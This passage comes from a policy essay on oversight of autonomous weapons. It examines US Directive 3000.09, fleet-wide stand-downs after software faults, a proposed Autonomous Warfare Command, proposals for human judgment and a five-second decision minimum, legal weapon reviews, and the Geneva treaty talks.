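The two supervised exemptions cover only weapons that attack objects. They make sense, because incoming missiles leave little time to respond and the weapon usually protects the people operating it. But a new weapon built to do Patriot's job would qualify for one of them, and Patriot has the best-documented record of shooting down friendly aircraft. The exemption depends on the weapon's intended targets, so it doesn't account for the danger seen in 2003, that the weapon could mistake an aircraft for a missile. Exempt weapons still have to pass tests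 and legal reviews.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the separate duty to test the weapon. A U.S. Congress provision, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would require the defense secretary to notify lawmakers of waivers, so they could at least ask why each was urgent.

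Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon about them repeatedly over several months and got no answer. The directive also requires weapons with AI to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for systems that people can audit and switch off. But in an October report by Congress's auditors, described by Eisner (2026), officials said that AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines.

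The directive also excludes mines, cyber weapons and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion probably covers most of what Maven does, so the directive may not require senior review of Maven, which helps choose a thousand targets a day, although it does require that review for a new drone that selects its own targets. CSIS argues that treating the chain of steps leading to a strike as a weapon system would require a new definition.

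### A fault on a Monday

Suppose four regional commands each have 50 drones of the same type, and each drone makes two attacks a day. Enemy troops arrive in an unfamiliar kind of truck, and the drones' software is changed to recognize it. After the change, the drones also mistake some ambulances for troop carriers, and 5 per cent of their attacks are now wrong, or 20 a day across the four commands. A crew in one region notices the mistakes by Monday evening.

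The directive requires the testing director to set standards for collecting data after fielding, and the owning service to monitor whether the weapon needs more tests, but it does not require that crew to report the fault. A good service would build a reporting system to meet those duties, but a service could also meet them by collecting the data and not reading it until the end of the quarter.

The regional commander can ground the 50 drones in that region, but the directive doesn't name anyone to ground the other 150. If the other three commands keep flying for six more days, the total will be 110 wrong attacks, compared with 20 if one order had grounded all the drones on Monday evening.

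The US directive requires no new test or approval if a commander lifts the halt and sends the drones out unchanged. Corrected software must be tested, but it needs another senior review only if the weapon has changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

The defense secretary can order every command to stop, and the head of the Navy ordered the 2017 pause without needing a special rule about ships. Other military regulations govern accident investigations. But when no rule specifies who must act or what should trigger a halt, the decision depends on someone senior hearing about the problem and being willing to interrupt operations, which commanders were in no hurry to do after the school in Minab.

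In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would fill part of this gap. The Arms Control Association reports that the law would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter most here because they give warning of a problem without anyone being killed.

In 2003 a repository would have collected the scattered reports of false Patriot tracks but would not have made anyone act on them. Higher command was already getting daily reports from one battalion.

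The committee also wants weapons to record the data and logic behind each target, to let operators supervise and intervene, and to have a fail-safe that allows manual control. Read strictly, the requirements for supervision, intervention and manual control could exclude a drone that has no link to anyone after launch. That seems at odds with the committee's urging the Pentagon to use lethal autonomous weapons as much as possible. The draft would also put the existing senior review into law, so that a defense secretary could not abolish it by rewriting a directive.

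None of this was law by early December. Congress was still working on the annual defence act, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose draft is dated 8 December.

### A command for autonomous warfare

A body responsible for drones in every service would be the obvious one to halt a whole fleet. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced something like it on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", and would combine buying drones with using them in combat. Hegseth wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to learn and adapt together quickly.

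Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command of this kind needs legislation. If Congress doesn't pass any, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers instead, according to the memo.

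The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems quickly and to deliver "persistent combat power". The published wording does not include a role for the command in reporting faults, grounding weapons or approving their return, but the details are still unsettled and it may gain one.

There is a good argument for giving the command the power to ground drones. It should know which units have which drones and which software they run, and a limited stand-down requires those records. Fast contact between soldiers and engineers would also shorten repairs.

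But a commander whose success depends on fielding large numbers of drones will be reluctant to ground them. Updates that spread corrections quickly can also spread new faults. It would be safer to let the command halt a fleet on its own but require an outside tester to agree before the weapons return, so that the people under pressure to resume don't decide alone. The testing director could fill that role if the office keeps enough staff.

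### Judgment across the whole engagement

Two proposals from 2026 try to give "appropriate human judgment" a clearer meaning. In January, Deveraux (2026) argued in *A Human-Centric Framework*, written for the US Army War College, that people worry too much about the last moments before a strike. He thinks the directive has detailed rules for developing autonomous weapons but gives commanders little guidance on when and how to use them.

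Deveraux dislikes the language of people in, on or out of the loop. He quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer, who says it "muddles more than it clarifies", because whether a person is in the loop depends on where one draws it. Nobody approves a Harpy's final strike, but somebody chose the weapon, the mission, the area and the time. Deveraux would look for human judgment in all of those decisions.

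His framework has four parts. The first is certification, which requires special training for the people who plan and launch autonomous attacks. He would also make one organization responsible for the subject, and suggests the Army's artillery or aviation centre. The second is authority. He thinks that if a trained staff has properly planned a lawful attack, the commander has exercised enough judgment to launch it, as with other destructive munitions. He warns against keeping that authority at needlessly high levels.

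The third part is restrictions on targets and situations. Planners would work through these with a checklist for each mission. The fourth is accountability when an attack goes wrong. Deveraux wants fixed procedures for reporting and investigating mistakes, and suggests a mishap database like the one the military uses for aviation safety. The lessons would go to developers, trainers and users.

The fourth part of the proposal is the best. Aviation is a good model because different bases fly the same type of aircraft, so a crack in one wing is a reason to inspect the others. This reasoning applies even more strongly to software, because copies of a program are more alike than wings are.

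Deveraux's account of authority is more doubtful. He says that "human beings are always in control" of autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. By that standard every weapon would pass, including the Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, because somebody designed it and chose the petrol station. A useful standard has to separate good planning from bad, so it depends mostly on his checklist. A checklist that covers how many civilians are in the area and how recent that information is would be much more valuable than one that covers whether a trained officer approved the plan.

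Making the judgment before launch also can't help when conditions change afterward. A commander may plan carefully for an empty road, only for a column of refugees to come down it after launch. Deveraux's approach suits short flights over places where little is likely to change, but long searches near civilians still require some way of stopping the weapon.

### A five-second minimum

In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. The group argues that an operator with less time can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice. Its proposal focuses on the moments just before an attack, which Deveraux thinks receive too much attention.

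The group fairly presents the objection that a fixed delay gives up some of the advantage a force gains by observing and acting faster than its enemy. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers 3.5 kilometres in five seconds. The crew of a close-in gun may have only a few seconds in total, so requiring a five-second wait would effectively ban them from defending the ship.

The proposal therefore excludes time-critical defensive systems and lets operational commanders waive the minimum. With those exceptions, it would mostly affect weapons that search for targets. The group wants humans to normally approve attacks by these weapons, and wants any exception to be justified for a particular mission.

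Five seconds is a very low minimum. The 20 seconds per name reported for Lavender would have satisfied the rule, as would the minute or so that the Patriot crew had before shooting down the Tornado. The rule could stop a weapon from attacking before anyone can react, but it can't make the person look at better evidence.

The law would also have to specify how the five-second minimum applies when several targets appear together. Suppose 20 drones approach one operator outside the excluded defensive cases. If the operator gets five seconds for each drone in turn, the last decision comes after 100 seconds, by which time a drone flying at 50 metres a second has travelled 5 kilometres. If all 20 periods run at once, the operator has a quarter of a second for each drone, which makes the minimum almost meaningless. The law would therefore have to limit the number of targets per person.

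Jamming creates a harder conflict because a drone that has lost contact won't get an answer however long it waits. Either it gives up the attack or a commander has to waive the rule before launch. The group accepts that jamming is the strongest military reason for autonomy, but points out that nobody can correct a mistake while the drone is jammed. Commanders who expect jamming every day would probably ask for a waiver every day, so Congress would need to see how often they asked.

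The group's second proposal deals with mistakes earlier, before the Pentagon awards a contract. A company would have to show that its AI system meets standards for robustness, oversight, verification, explainability and privacy. A standard document called a model card would describe the training data, the tests, the known failure modes and the suitable uses. Before sending a model to Germany, a buyer could then see that its training images came from Houston, where the landscape is quite different.

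This would address shared faults before anyone buys hundreds of copies, when the Pentagon still has the most influence over the supplier. But the card can list only failures that somebody has already found. For it to help later, the company would have to update it and send the new version to every unit with the weapon. The aviation-style database that Deveraux suggests could supply the information, so the two proposals would work better together.

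### Legal reviews

Both the directive and the Geneva draft rely on lawyers to review weapons before use. The duty to review them comes from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined that protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. The directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development, a full one before fielding, and reviews of modified weapons.

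A lawyer reviewing a weapon asks, among other things, whether users can aim it at a lawful target and limit its effects. This is fairly simple to answer for a rifle, but for an autonomous weapon the answer depends on what its software will do in a particular place. The lawyer therefore needs the engineers' test results, and would find it hard to honestly approve a weapon whose behavior nobody can predict.

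Software updates also make it unclear when a weapon counts as a new one and needs another legal review. If engineers retrain a targeting model every week, a full review each time would be impractical, but a review from two years ago may no longer describe the system in use. States could set in advance how much a model's behaviour may change in standard tests before another legal review is required.

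Legal review would not necessarily have caught the failures of 2003. Shooting down ballistic missiles is plainly lawful, and a lawyer could have approved Patriot for that purpose without discovering that a descending Tornado matched one of its missile profiles. Governments also rarely publish their reviews, so one country seldom learns from a problem another has found.

### The draft in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in a group of government experts for almost a decade. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that they still have no agreed definition. They have a draft, usually called the rolling text.

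The draft's main requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This has the same weakness as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels", since states can disagree about what is appropriate in a given context. The draft goes a little further by adding "control", because a commander might exercise judgment when launching a Harpy but have no control over it ten minutes later.

The draft's more concrete provisions would have states limit the types of target a weapon may attack, along with the area, duration and scale of its use. The limit on scale is the most useful against a shared fault. If a weapon may make only two attacks before a person checks the results, an error can affect only those two attacks before the check. The draft also covers ways to deactivate a weapon, including mechanisms that make it switch itself off, which would work even after the radio link has failed.

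The remaining provisions include legal review and the investigation of accidents. In the Geneva draft, investigation is mainly for accountability under the law of war. This leaves a gap, because a fault can make a weapon attack the wrong target without anyone having broken the law. A state that investigated only suspected violations might find that the operators acted lawfully and close the case, leaving the fault in every copy of the weapon.

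Deactivation is similarly limited because it stops only one weapon. A stand-down requires someone to recognize that the problem behind one bad attack could affect the rest of the fleet, and to give the order. None of these provisions assigns that job to anyone. A treaty couldn't easily name the officer responsible, but it could require each state to name one and to set conditions for returning the weapons to service.

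### Two more years

In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a treaty by 2026. When the convention's members met in November 2026, they agreed instead to continue work until 2028. They did not decide whether the result would be legally binding.

The states seeking a treaty think the talks have gone on long enough. The Cove cites a joint statement to the expert group from September 2025, in which 42 of these states supported moving to negotiations based on the draft. They argue that armies are buying these weapons now and that states will break voluntary promises under pressure. Ukraine's reported trials in Crimea, which seem to go against its own rules on autonomous targeting, offer some support for this argument.

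The United States has long opposed a new treaty. It argues that the law of war already applies to these weapons and that states should implement it through national measures, the main American one being Directive 3000.09. This argument is weaker because the directive does not cover what happens after a fault appears, and because the president has ordered a rewrite whose contents nobody outside the government has seen.

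Russia also holds that existing law is sufficient and resists new binding rules. This position is hard to separate from its interest in the weapons, given what Ukrainian investigators found in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine and the United States also have military reasons for wanting such drones.

Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any member can block a binding text. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Most countries joined that treaty, and it made the mines much less acceptable, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, five European members that feared a Russian attack began to withdraw from it.

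A binding text without the main military powers would therefore mostly constrain states that already intended to be careful. If those powers accepted a voluntary text instead, it might lead to more testing and better safeguards, but nothing would compel them to follow it in a war. Some treaty supporters would still choose the binding text, because a clear rule can shape what companies build and what later governments consider normal.

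### Prohibition instead of supervision

The ICRC wants binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. The rules would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, even under supervision, and restrict all others.

The case for the second ban starts from a difference in when people and objects can lawfully be attacked. A ballistic missile is a lawful target for as long as it flies, but a soldier stops being a lawful target on surrendering or when too badly wounded to fight. Medics also wear uniforms but are protected from attack. Civilians may be attacked only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

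Suppose 100 people in uniform are in a drone's search area, and ten of them are either medics, badly wounded, or trying to surrender. A drone that targets uniforms and recognizes them perfectly will attack all 100, including the ten the law protects, without making a recognition error. Engineers could train it to recognize raised hands or a red cross, but people surrender in many ways, and a wounded person lying still may look much like a sniper.

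A supervisor could in principle spot the difference, as Ukrainian drone pilots did when Russian soldiers surrendered to their drones. But the supervisor needs a working link, a clear picture and enough time, and jamming cuts the link just when an army most wants autonomy. The experiments on automation bias suggest that some supervisors would accept the machine's label even with a good picture. A ban does not depend on the supervisor's link, picture, time or judgment.

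A rule against launching anything that hunts people would also be easier for a commander to apply than one requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control", because it leaves less to interpret.

The strongest military objection to a ban is that it would give up an advantage at the front line. In a trench system with no civilians for miles, an autonomous drone might kill enemy soldiers with fewer mistakes than a frightened infantryman, and the attacking side would not have to send anyone in. Heller would add that if machines do come to follow the law better than soldiers, forbidding them will lead to more deaths. Part of the ICRC's answer is the principle that software should not decide to kill a person, whatever its error rate.

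The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is also less clear than it looks. A weapon that targets trucks kills the drivers. If it misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, the passengers die whether or not the law allows it to target people on foot. The ban would have covered the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, which reportedly attacked anything they found, but probably not the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, because its software seems to have been looking for propane tanks.

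Checking compliance would be difficult too. A drone that hunts tanks and one that hunts soldiers can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software. Inspectors could count missiles under the old nuclear treaties, but counting drones wouldn't show what they target, and a force could switch thousands of them overnight by changing the software. Outsiders would mostly have to rely on wreckage, as the Ukrainians did with the Molniya, and encryption may prevent them from reading the software in it.
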